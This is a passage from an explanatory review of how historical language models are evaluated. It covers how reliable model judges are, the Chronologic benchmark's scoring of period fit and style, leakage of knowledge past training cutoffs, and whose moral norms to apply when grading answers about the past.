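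Chen and colleagues found nearly the same level of agreement on legal questions in Chinese. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions, and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.36% of the criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. The percentage is lower than the 90% in the invented example above, but the kappa is higher because chance agreement, calculated from these two figures, works out to only about 50%.

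The judge and the experts agreed on the order of 90% of the pairs of models, while the judge and three other model judges agreed on about 99%. Some of this gap must arise because they ranked different sets of models. The experts ranked only six fairly capable models, whereas the model judges ranked all 18, including four that scored below 20% and were easy to place at the bottom. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that model judges share preferences that people don't have.

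High agreement can also hide errors that mostly go in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against an official answer and agreed with the human raters 88.3% of the time. The judge rejected an answer people had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, but accepted one they had rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. The kappa between the judge and the human raters works out at 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two human raters.

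The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. A judge this strict would also fail a historical model that dated a law to "the early twenties" if the reference answer was March 1921. The rubric should therefore specify how exact a date has to be.

### Answers that need interpretation

Historians often want to know what a writer took for granted but may never have stated. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested a model judge on a similar task, using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. For each of 712 excerpts, five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all the sentences on general scales such as faithfulness and coherence, and trained people rated 60 of them.

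The judge and the people put the same two models at the bottom, but they disagreed about which model was best. The rank correlation was 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models. With the ratings converted to the same five-point scale, the judge's average for each model differed from the people's by 0.91 points on average. The coherence scale barely distinguished individual sentences, because 59 of the 60 got the same score.

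In one of the largest disagreements, an interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this description an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. In another, a speaker said little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model described this as an account of extensive teaching experience. People gave that 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge penalised sound inferences and rewarded sentences that matched the topic of the original.

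A judge with this habit would mark down good historical analysis. The invented answer about the married teacher rests on the unstated assumption that a wife's salary is an extra. A model that pointed out this assumption would be doing what historians want, but it might lose marks for adding something that isn't in the text.

The study is limited because its judge was an older model that used general scales and had no reference answer. The human ratings were also uncertain, with an ICC of only about 0.5 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three, so one historian's marks would be a weak standard for checking a judge on questions like these.

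Model judges can also agree closely on a mark that none of the human examiners gave. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam to which three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. Three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the examiner who gave 1 point thought this deserved minimal credit. The model judges also identified the omission but deducted much less for it.

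The judges' scores were a compromise between examiners who disagreed about whether one omission ruins an answer. The examiners' average was 5.3, so comparing averages would make the judges look excellent. Historians could disagree in the same way about a single anachronism, and the judges' close agreement would conceal it.

### Judges that are consistent but wrong

Some small model judges give the same answer the same mark almost every time, but their marks still don't track people's judgments. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

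| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average points above the human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

A narrow spread in answer quality can't explain the low correlations, because the nine people's scores for the same answers correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The judges' rubric described general qualities such as correctness and clarity, and included no reference answers. The judges were also much weaker models than Lin's. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a small model from the effect of missing reference answers.

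Judges often give generous marks when they have nothing to compare an answer with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale. Their scores also varied from one run to the next, unlike those of Tiwari's judges.

Historians may have to choose a judge before any expert has graded anything. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this situation and tries it on two versions of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The steps are to define what to measure, look for missing or constant scores, compare cheap local judges with two commercial ones, test for favouritism, and check whether the conclusion depends on which judge is used. The last step is to have experts grade a sample, which the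 researchers have not yet done.

Two of the three local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, passed the comparison with the commercial judges. For each of them, on six of the seven measures, the researchers could not distinguish its correlation with the commercial judges from the correlation between those two judges. They then chose Qwen3.8-27B because its scores were closer overall to the commercial judges' scores. The procedure also exposed several problems:

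- GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six test conditions. Scores like that raise percentage agreement without showing that the judge can tell answers apart.
- Some of the coach's replies ran on into repeated or unrelated text. The local judge Granite-4.2-30B gave these almost the same relevance score as normal replies (0.979 and 0.992).
- GPT-6.1 Sol found invented claims in 39 answers that no other judge flagged. It may have been more careful than the others or simply mistaken, and only an expert could settle that.

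The choice of judge also mattered far more here than in Lin's experiment. The average correctness score for one version of the coach ranged from 0.730 to 0.950 depending on the judge, while the two versions differed by at most 0.036 under any one judge. All the judges had a reference answer for correctness, but it was only one example of good feedback, written by another model, and they applied a general five-level scale. For most historical questions, the available grading material is closer to this than to an exam board's official answer.

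Having several judges vote helps less than one might hope, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent. The median of the three did not beat the most accurate single judge on any test set. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers could identify the best one only after seeing the results.

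### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge model that can't answer a question correctly may grade replies against its own wrong answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 model answers that people had labelled for correctness, including answers to a new set of finance questions. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, but agreed much more often with the human labels when given good reference answers written by people.

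*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models given a reference answer could correctly grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Lin's removal experiment fits that finding, since the judges graded adequately without an official answer only where they could work it out.

For historical questions, this problem is worst on obscure local matters. A modern model can probably give the date the First World War began, but it may lack the information that Livingston, Montana, let married women teach in the late 1890s. Luo and colleagues dropped the questions that Gemini answered wrongly, but they could have kept those questions by using reference answers written by historians. Researchers can find the risky questions by having the judge answer them first and comparing its answers with the reference answers.

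The reference material has to be right for the time and place. When Kumar and colleagues gave a model judge a plausible but wrong document, the number of errors it wrongly flagged per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. A historian who attached Australian newspapers to a question about Montana could cause similar errors.

### How far this carries over to historical and moral questions

The good results should also hold for historical questions with one documented answer, such as the year of an event or the wording of a rule. A cheap commercial model that is given the correct answer will probably grade these about as well as an expensive one, although it may be too strict about vague replies.

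Most questions about what people believed have no official answer, and a single reference answer could be as harmful as the reference summaries were. A list of documented views from both sides is safer, and the supporting extracts may not need to be long. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. But their tests used answers that were supposed to follow from the source, and a view can be authentic to 1925 even if it appears in none of the extracts.

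A small judge could probably handle the criterion about mentioning disagreement in the rubric for the married teacher, because that only requires reading the answer. It could also check the verdict and reasons against a list of documented ones. The criterion about events after 1930 is harder, because the judge has to recognise each event and know its date. If the historian added a criterion about whether the reasoning is typical of its time, the judge would have to interpret the answer, and Han and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it with that.

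Anchors take little work to add, and historians can make them harder than Lin's. *GPBam* (2026), a test built from German public law exams, is a better model for anchors than *FrontierFinance* (2026), which compares judges with and without detailed rubrics. GPBam's judges grade the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A historian could likewise submit a real opinion from the wrong decade or country and a reply that only restates the question. If the judge gives either one a good mark, its agreement with other judges is no reason to trust it.

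Moral questions have an official answer only relative to a norm. If the rubric names the 1979 UN convention, a small model can check whether a reply approves of dismissing a woman because she married. This task is close to comparing an answer with a reference. Grading the quality of moral reasoning is more like grading Lin's essays, on which the judges gave everyone nearly the same mark. Even if the judges agreed perfectly on the first task, that would show only that they had applied the convention in the same way, and people who reject the convention would have no reason to accept the score.

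None of these experiments had historians grade answers about the past. The closest comparisons are the two tests in law and finance, where experts wrote the criteria for each question and the better judges reached a kappa of about 0.6. Historians who use a small judge without such criteria should expect lower agreement until they have checked its marks against their own.

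## How can anyone tell whether an answer fits its period?

Nobody from 1914 is alive to say whether an answer sounds right for that year, and historians find it hard to tell. Researchers have had more success putting a model's answer beside passages that people wrote at the time and asking which fits the period better.

### Imitations of 1914

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried two inexpensive ways of getting a modern model to write like a book from 1905 to 1914. The first was prompting with instructions and either one or 20 sample passages. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on about 2,000 passages from the period. For comparison, they also used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

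Their automated judge was a small language model they had trained to estimate when a passage was published. They compared its estimates for real passages with those for each model's writing, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Writer | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one sample passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o with 20 sample passages | 0.350 |
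| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

By this measure, fine-tuning worked almost perfectly and prompting failed. But the judge was trained only to predict dates, and it could probably do that from crude features of style.

The researchers chose 250 passages for a harder test with human readers, all on subjects that people understood differently when the passages were written. In one, from 1913, the author imagined a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini answered it.

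Three experts first judged, one answer at a time, whether each was plausible for 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.554. They often had to look things up, and they struggled with questions such as how ethnocentric an answer should be. They accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of GPT-4o-mini's. Nobody judged the real passages this way, so it is hard to say how good 80% is.

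Real passages might have scored well below 100%. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) gave two literature scholars 20 paragraphs, half of them genuine Victorian prose and half written by a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. The scholars judged the genuine paragraphs to be machine-made 45% of the time. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was an expression from the 1990s. He also accepted a machine-written paragraph as genuine because it was so boring. Two readers and 20 paragraphs are too few to estimate an error rate, but a historian grading answers alone could easily misdate a word in the same way.

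Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens then showed a new group of experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asked them to pick the one written in the period. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. So the experts could still often tell the fine-tuned model's imitations from real prose.

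The human results are not fully comparable with the automated judge's, because the versions that people read had been fine-tuned on only about 200 passages each. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch follow historical divisions more closely than fine-tuned ones.

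### A context for every question

In September 2026, Underwood and colleagues built a full test, Chronologic, on this kind of comparison. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, textbooks, trial records and novels. They began with a random selection of books and removed well-known authors, whose work commercial models might have memorised. They then added texts with perspectives the sample lacked, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in 60 obscure names from the books, and all 240 attempts failed.

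About two fifths of the questions ask the model to supply missing text, and almost a third ask it to write a passage or a line of dialogue. The rest test knowledge and reasoning. For 62 of these, the correct reply is "insufficient information". One of the 62 asks about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. A model that lists the antenna's real advantages gets this wrong, because nobody had a ferrite rod antenna until the 1940s.

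Every question comes with a description of who should be answering. For a simple fact, this may be only a date and a nationality, while for a matter of opinion it describes the author and the book. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. The reference answer is Basu's own, which gives the credit to Indians, noting that they founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay with deciding the matter in favour of English.

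The 1882 extract would pass the basic period standard, since somebody wrote it at the time, but it fails here because Basu would not have said it. Chronologic applies a narrower standard, under which the answer has to suit a particular kind of person in a particular place and year. In the married teacher example, the right answer would depend on whether the description was of a school board defending its marriage bar or of the women's clubs of Billings, which would have given opposite answers.

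### Scoring the style

Chronologic scores style separately from substance. Underwood and colleagues explain why with two sentences about blood flow. The first, from an 1888 medical textbook, is "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." The second, from a modern model, is "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." All the model's words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The difference also affects the meaning slightly, because "real cause" implies there is only one.

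Few readers would notice this, so the researchers trained two small models to detect such differences. One estimates the date of a passage. Its typical error is about 17 years even on authentic text, so they don't simply check whether it gives the right year. Instead, they take an answer meant for 1880, collect real passages of similar length from 1870 to 1890, and find where the answer's dating error ranks among theirs. If a model wrote exactly like the period, its answers would be spread evenly through these rankings. The score depends on how far they are from an even spread:

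**date fidelity = 100 × (1 − (W − W₀) ÷ (0.5 − W₀))**

W is the model's distance from an even spread, and W₀ is the average distance for samples of real prose of the same size, which is above 0 because of chance variation. If W is smaller than W₀, it is treated as equal to W₀. If every answer fell at the same extreme, W would be 0.5 and the score would be 0. For example, a W₀ of 0.02 and a W of 0.14 give a score of 75.

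The other small model classifies text as written by a human or by a language model, and is right about 88% of the time. The researchers advise against giving its score much weight because fine-tuning can raise it quite easily.

### Pass or fail

For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the judge. It compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer, without being told which is which, and either picks the more accurate and relevant one or declares a tie. The tested model passes if its answer wins or ties.

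Underwood and colleagues tested the judge on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. It failed to reject 2.7% of the wrong answers, and they estimate that it would wrongly reject 4.2% of the right ones. These rates are low partly because the researchers moved a question to their other scoring method whenever the judge failed to reject more than a quarter of its wrong answers.

### Graded comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

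The other 346 questions include all the writing tasks, for which pass or fail is too crude. Each has at least one authentic answer and three to seven alternatives, most of them wrong and a few partly acceptable. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of answers in both orders and chooses the one that better fits the context. Its rubric lists reasons for rejecting an answer. When neither answer in a pair is authentic, the judge is also given an authentic one as a guide.

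The Bradley-Terry model converts these wins and losses into a strength for each answer, much as chess ratings do for players. If θₐ and θᵦ are the strengths of answers a and b, then:

**probability that a beats b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θₐ − θᵦ))**

Two equally strong answers each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

One question asks whether rifled guns will replace large smooth-bore guns, as an engineer in the US Army might have answered in 1861. The six answers used for comparison have these strengths:

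| Answer | Strength (θ) |
|---|---|
| Authentic passage | 4.33 |
| Another authentic passage | 1.40 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5, which the researchers rated half acceptable | 1.34 |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| Extract from a text of 1873 | −2.33 |
| Extract from a text of 1864 | −3.12 |

GPT-4o answered that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The judge compared this answer twice with each of the six. The answer beat both extracts and lost to both imitations each time, probably because it was too confident about the future of rifled guns. If it also lost to the authentic passages each time, it won four of its 12 comparisons.

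The best estimate of the answer's strength is roughly the value at which the formula predicts four wins. The paper's estimate is −1.65. At that strength, the answer's chances of beating the six others, from top to bottom, are about 0.00, 0.05, 0.05, 0.49, 0.66 and 0.81. These add up to 2.06 expected wins, or about 4.1 when each comparison takes place twice.

To turn strengths into scores, the researchers measured how far an answer's strength was from the average strength of the authentic answers to the same question. Here that average is 2.87, and GPT-4o's answer is about 4.5 below it. A curve converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1, which gives GPT-4o's answer 0.159. The researchers fitted the curve mainly on 80 questions with more than one authentic answer, holding out one authentic answer at a time and scoring it as if a model had written it. They set the curve so that an average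 authentic answer scores 0.90.

The researchers chose 0.90 as the score for an average authentic answer, to make the scale more comparable with the pass-or-fail questions. Without this adjustment, such an answer would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that a historian would find the answer acceptable.

Authentic answers can also score quite differently from each other. With the slope implied by GPT-4o's result, the curve would give the weaker authentic passage about 0.72 and Claude Opus 5's imitation 0.71. The exact gaps are uncertain too. If every authentic answer beats every wrong one, the results can't show by how much, so the size of the gap depends largely on a statistical assumption.

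### What the models scored

The table gives some of the results for free writing, where the models compose their own answers. All the scores are out of 100.

| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
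| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

The best writing score was 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average about 90. The strongest models know the facts and can match the date, but they exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time would not have, and their female characters can be too pious. Talkie wrote better answers than GPT-4o but scored less than half as much as GPT-5.6.

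The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 shows why style and substance need separate scores. Its date fidelity was almost perfect, but its writing score was only 53.8, and it became much worse at filling in missing text.

For the row marked "wrong contexts", Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered as the wrong kind of person. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop in writing, so the descriptions matter. But GPT-5.4 still wrote better answers with the wrong contexts (54.3) than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones (44.0). Much of the score must therefore come from more general abilities, such as following instructions and picking up clues from the question. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at adopting a historical viewpoint.

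The models were better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. When reasoning models had to choose between an authentic answer and one of their own that had scored below 0.5, they chose the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate how well they represent the past.

### The check by six people

Underwood and colleagues also checked whether people would rank the answers the same way the automated ranking did. They took two models' answers to each of 90 questions and had two people from a group of six choose the better answer in each pair. The two people agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, and people agreed with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

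Agreement was low partly because the researchers deliberately included many close pairs. They were more interested in whether agreement rose with the gap in scores, and it did. The chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50% and rises by about 5 percentage points for every 10 points between the two models' writing scores. The preference becomes statistically significant at a gap of about 11 points.

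By that rule, people would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to talkie's about 69% of the time, even though the two models' scores are almost 39 points apart. The differences in writing between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are too small to matter. The check supports the order of the models, but it can't show that 71.7 is the right score for the best one. Nobody has measured how well people would do on the test.

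### Why authentic answers can look unlikely to a modern model

Chronologic has another scoring method, in which the model writes nothing. Researchers measure the probability that the model gives to each token of the authentic answer and of the wrong ones, and average over the answer's length:

**average log-likelihood = (sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities) ÷ (number of tokens)**

The model gets the question right if an authentic answer has the highest average. This works only for models whose probabilities the researchers can inspect, which excludes most commercial ones.

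| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before conversational training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| The same design, trained on modern web text | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

Talkie leads in every column. Some modern models do worse than chance on the first two kinds of question, which means they systematically prefer wrong answers.

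This happens because the measure rewards familiar wording as well as correct content. Suppose a modern model gives the tokens of an authentic answer an average probability of 0.10 because the phrasing is old-fashioned. A wrong answer in modern English has 12 tokens, and the model gives 11 of them a probability of 0.20 and the one containing the mistake 0.01. The wrong answer still scores higher, with an average of about 0.16 (a geometric mean, since the formula uses logarithms), because the mistake affects only one token while the style affects all of them. Style has little influence on a short factual answer such as "Duke of Anjou", which is why the modern models come much closer to talkie on knowledge. Modern models also wrote many of the wrong answers, which probably makes the problem worse.

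Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in a test of common sense, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the questions in older prose and settings while keeping the difficulty the same. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Two historical models improved by about 4 points each, while talkie's score did not change significantly.

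A high likelihood score would help a historian who wants to know how probable a given remark was in 1870 compared with 1910. It is less useful for predicting how well a model will answer a question in its own words, as talkie's results show.

### Knowledge before the cutoff, leakage after it

A model trained on old texts may also contain information from after its cutoff. In Luo and colleagues' test of historical events, a correct answer counts as knowledge if the event happened before the model's cutoff and as leakage if it happened after.

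For example, TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but it said that the International Labour Organization was founded in 1919. The date is right, so the answer is evidence of leakage. The same answer from talkie would have counted as knowledge, because talkie's cutoff is 1930.

The table gives the share of events each model described correctly, first under the strict rule, which requires the right year, and then under the relaxed rule.

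| Model | Cutoff | Before the cutoff (knowledge) | After the cutoff (leakage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version under the strict rule | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The two columns have to be read together. TimeCapsule shows no leakage, but it also recalls almost nothing about events before its cutoff, so its training data could have included later events that it can't recall either. Talkie's low leakage is better evidence because it can recall a good deal. Still, in an earlier run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, so a single run can miss some leaks.

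The relaxed figures are also less certain than the strict ones. For talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. A model can sometimes guess a correct detail from the question, and that guess might count under the relaxed rule.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to publications that libraries had catalogued under the year they began. One was a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882 and included a later volume describing the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The other was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789 and eventually mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

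Leaked books can also make a model look more knowledgeable about its own period, since a modern history of the 1780s contains many correct facts about the 1780s. A test of events can't detect attitudes that have leaked from later decades. A model could mention no later events and still give an opinion about married teachers that nobody held before 1913.

### Models without a date

A cutoff is the latest date a model should know about, but it doesn't determine which year the model's answers treat as the present. Talkie's answer that Buchanan was president and Lincoln would follow him would have been right in the winter of 1860–61. Res Obscura's Breen reports that Talkie may also name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Each answer fits some year in the training text, but they can't both be right for the same year.

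The right grade for the Buchanan answer depends on the date in the rubric. If the question asks for the view from 1930, the answer is wrong by about 70 years. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a model has adopted a 19th-century persona. One of its conditions is that the model treats a 19th-century date as the present. Answering Buchanan would meet that condition, but answering Hoover would not. If the question gives no date, the grader has no good reason to prefer either answer.

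Even the cutoff is not sharp. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese texts chosen to end at 1840 and measured how poorly it predicted accounts of events from different years, relative to a modern model. The measure rose gradually rather than jumping at 1840, from 0.95 for the 1790s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. This is probably mainly because the court records in the training text stop at 1820. The method shows which sources the model was trained on, but it can't identify a single cutoff year.

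Talkie's apparent date also depends on how one measures it. Its median reply to "what year is it?" was around 1860, but on Chronologic its style was on average 12.6 years too modern for the date requested. Breen attributes the conversational version's Victorian manner to the etiquette manuals used to train it, one of which dates from 1859. The style may sound later because more of the training text comes from the later decades.

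van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a similar split in modern models. They asked models for the current year, and separately looked at which verb the models expected after phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that expects "was" is treating 1960 as past. Before fine-tuning, a small model called OLMo2-1B gave very different years depending on the wording of the question. After fine-tuning it always said 2023, and when the researchers shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data, its stated year shifted with them. That fits Breen's explanation, although nobody has run this experiment on talkie.

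Telling a model what year it is may not make its answers fit that year. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the instructions, a version of the model that they had trained to use such instructions repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of the years they tried, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. Some larger models did better and others did worse, and the best of them matched only 53.3% of the time. If a historian tells a model that it is 1925 and it gives the right year, its other answers may therefore still not fit. It is safer to ask several questions whose answers changed during the period, such as who is president and which wars are over, and to check that the replies all fit 1925.

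## How are moral answers scored when moral standards differ and change?

A grader can look up who was president in 1925, but no record can settle whether a school board was right to dismiss a teacher for marrying. To score a model's answer to that question, the grader has to choose whose norms to apply. The main options are the norms of the period, the view of most people today and the judgment of experts. The grader can also score only the quality of the reasoning.

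### The norms of the period

People often say that we must judge the past by the standards of its time. It seems unfair, for example, to fault people in 1925 for breaking a convention that the UN adopted in 1979.

In *Don't We Have To Judge People By The Standards Of Their Time?*, the historian Erin Bartram (2020) thinks that historians should understand why people acted as they did before assessing their choices, and should be more lenient when people lacked information that might have changed their minds. But she objects that no society has a single standard view of anything. Her example is the slaveholding founders of the United States, who lived under laws that affirmed their right to own people. Enslaved people, free black people and some white people believed that slavery was wrong, and many white Americans knew of the objections and rejected them.

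The married teacher example has the same problem. If the norm is whatever most school boards did, Mrs Christie's answer that only efficiency should count is scored as morally wrong, which few people would accept. If the norm is any view somebody defended at the time, both answers pass, and the moral score only repeats the period score. Period norms are useful for describing what people approved of, but they make a poor moral standard.

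### Williams and Fricker on judging the past

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a more careful version of the idea in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which he called the relativism of distance. It depends on whether another way of life is a real option for us, meaning we could adopt it in our actual circumstances without deceiving ourselves or losing our hold on reality. The lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai are not real options for anyone now. Williams argued that when an outlook is this remote, words like "right" and "wrong" lose their point, and we can reasonably withhold judgment on it. We can't avoid judging an outlook that is a real option, because we have to decide whether to live by it. He suggested that judgments about justice might still apply at any distance.

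Williams's argument does little to protect the marriage bar from moral judgment. School boards still exist, and some people still think a wife should leave paid work to others, so the outlook is close enough to ours to judge. The complaint against the bar is also about justice. The same is probably true of most moral questions that researchers put to models trained on text from the 19th and early 20th centuries. The argument matters more for a model meant to represent the 13th century.

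Miranda Fricker replied in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (2010) that Williams suspends too much moral judgment. She separates judging an action wrong from blaming the person who did it, and argues that blame is fair only if we could have expected the person to know better, which depends on the moral ideas available to them. Fricker distinguishes routine moral thinking, which uses ideas that everyone in a society shares, from exceptional thinking, which goes beyond them. We can't fairly blame people for failing to be exceptional, although we may be disappointed in them and can still say that what they did was wrong.

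Scoring a verdict is closer to judging whether it is wrong than to assigning blame, so a grader who agrees with Fricker can fail the board's verdict without condemning the people who held it. The grader could use a separate criterion to record whether the objection was in circulation. It was in circulation in the United States by 1925, since Mrs Christie had made it in 1913 and the town of Livingston had lifted its rule in 1896. Historians would have to judge whether it had become routine by then, and their answer might differ between Montana and New South Wales.

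### Today's majority

Researchers can measure the majority view with a survey, and it reflects the people who will use a model. But a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three people agree that a board is right to dismiss a married teacher if, and only if, two claims are both true. If they vote on each claim and on the verdict, a majority can accept both claims and still reject the dismissal.

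| | A husband's wage is enough for a couple | Scarce jobs should go to those who need them most | The board is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a problem for tests that treat the pooled judgments of a crowd as the truth. Even when each person is consistent, the majority can accept two claims and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Different ways of pooling the votes give different results, and Snoswell and colleagues see no principled way to choose among them.

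Majority opinion also changes. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) cites figures from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, in which the share of people who said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. A model that gave this same answer in both years would have disagreed with most Americans in 1973 and agreed with most of them in 2021.

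### Why "accuracy" assumes moral progress

A researcher who scores a 1925 answer by today's moral norms and reports the result as "accuracy" is assuming that today's norms are closer to the truth. A similar assumption about factual beliefs is usually easy to defend, because later observers had more evidence. But a change in moral opinion doesn't by itself show which view is right.

Someone who believes in moral progress can reply that people often changed their minds for good reasons. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the abolition of slavery and the end of inhumane punishments as examples of progress. A defender can also point to specific improvements in a smaller case, the marriage bar. Experience overturned the stereotype of the distracted wife, and employers had rarely held men to the same rule. The new norm also considers the interests of the woman who loses her job,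 which the old argument left out. These would be good reasons even if opinion had moved in the opposite direction.

Sceptics can answer that norms sometimes spread for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Why Modernist Value Changes?* reports an informal poll on what caused modern changes in values. On a scale where the top cause scored 100, growing confidence in rational analysis scored 85 and the influence of fashionable elites scored 44. The poll can't show what caused the changes, but it includes both kinds of cause. A defender of progress would have to show that good reasons helped cause the particular change.

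The defence is convincing for some changes, including this one, but researchers have to make it for each norm. It doesn't justify treating every current majority belief as correct. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting "agreement with the 1979 convention" instead of "moral accuracy", and then arguing separately that the convention is right.

### Expert judgment

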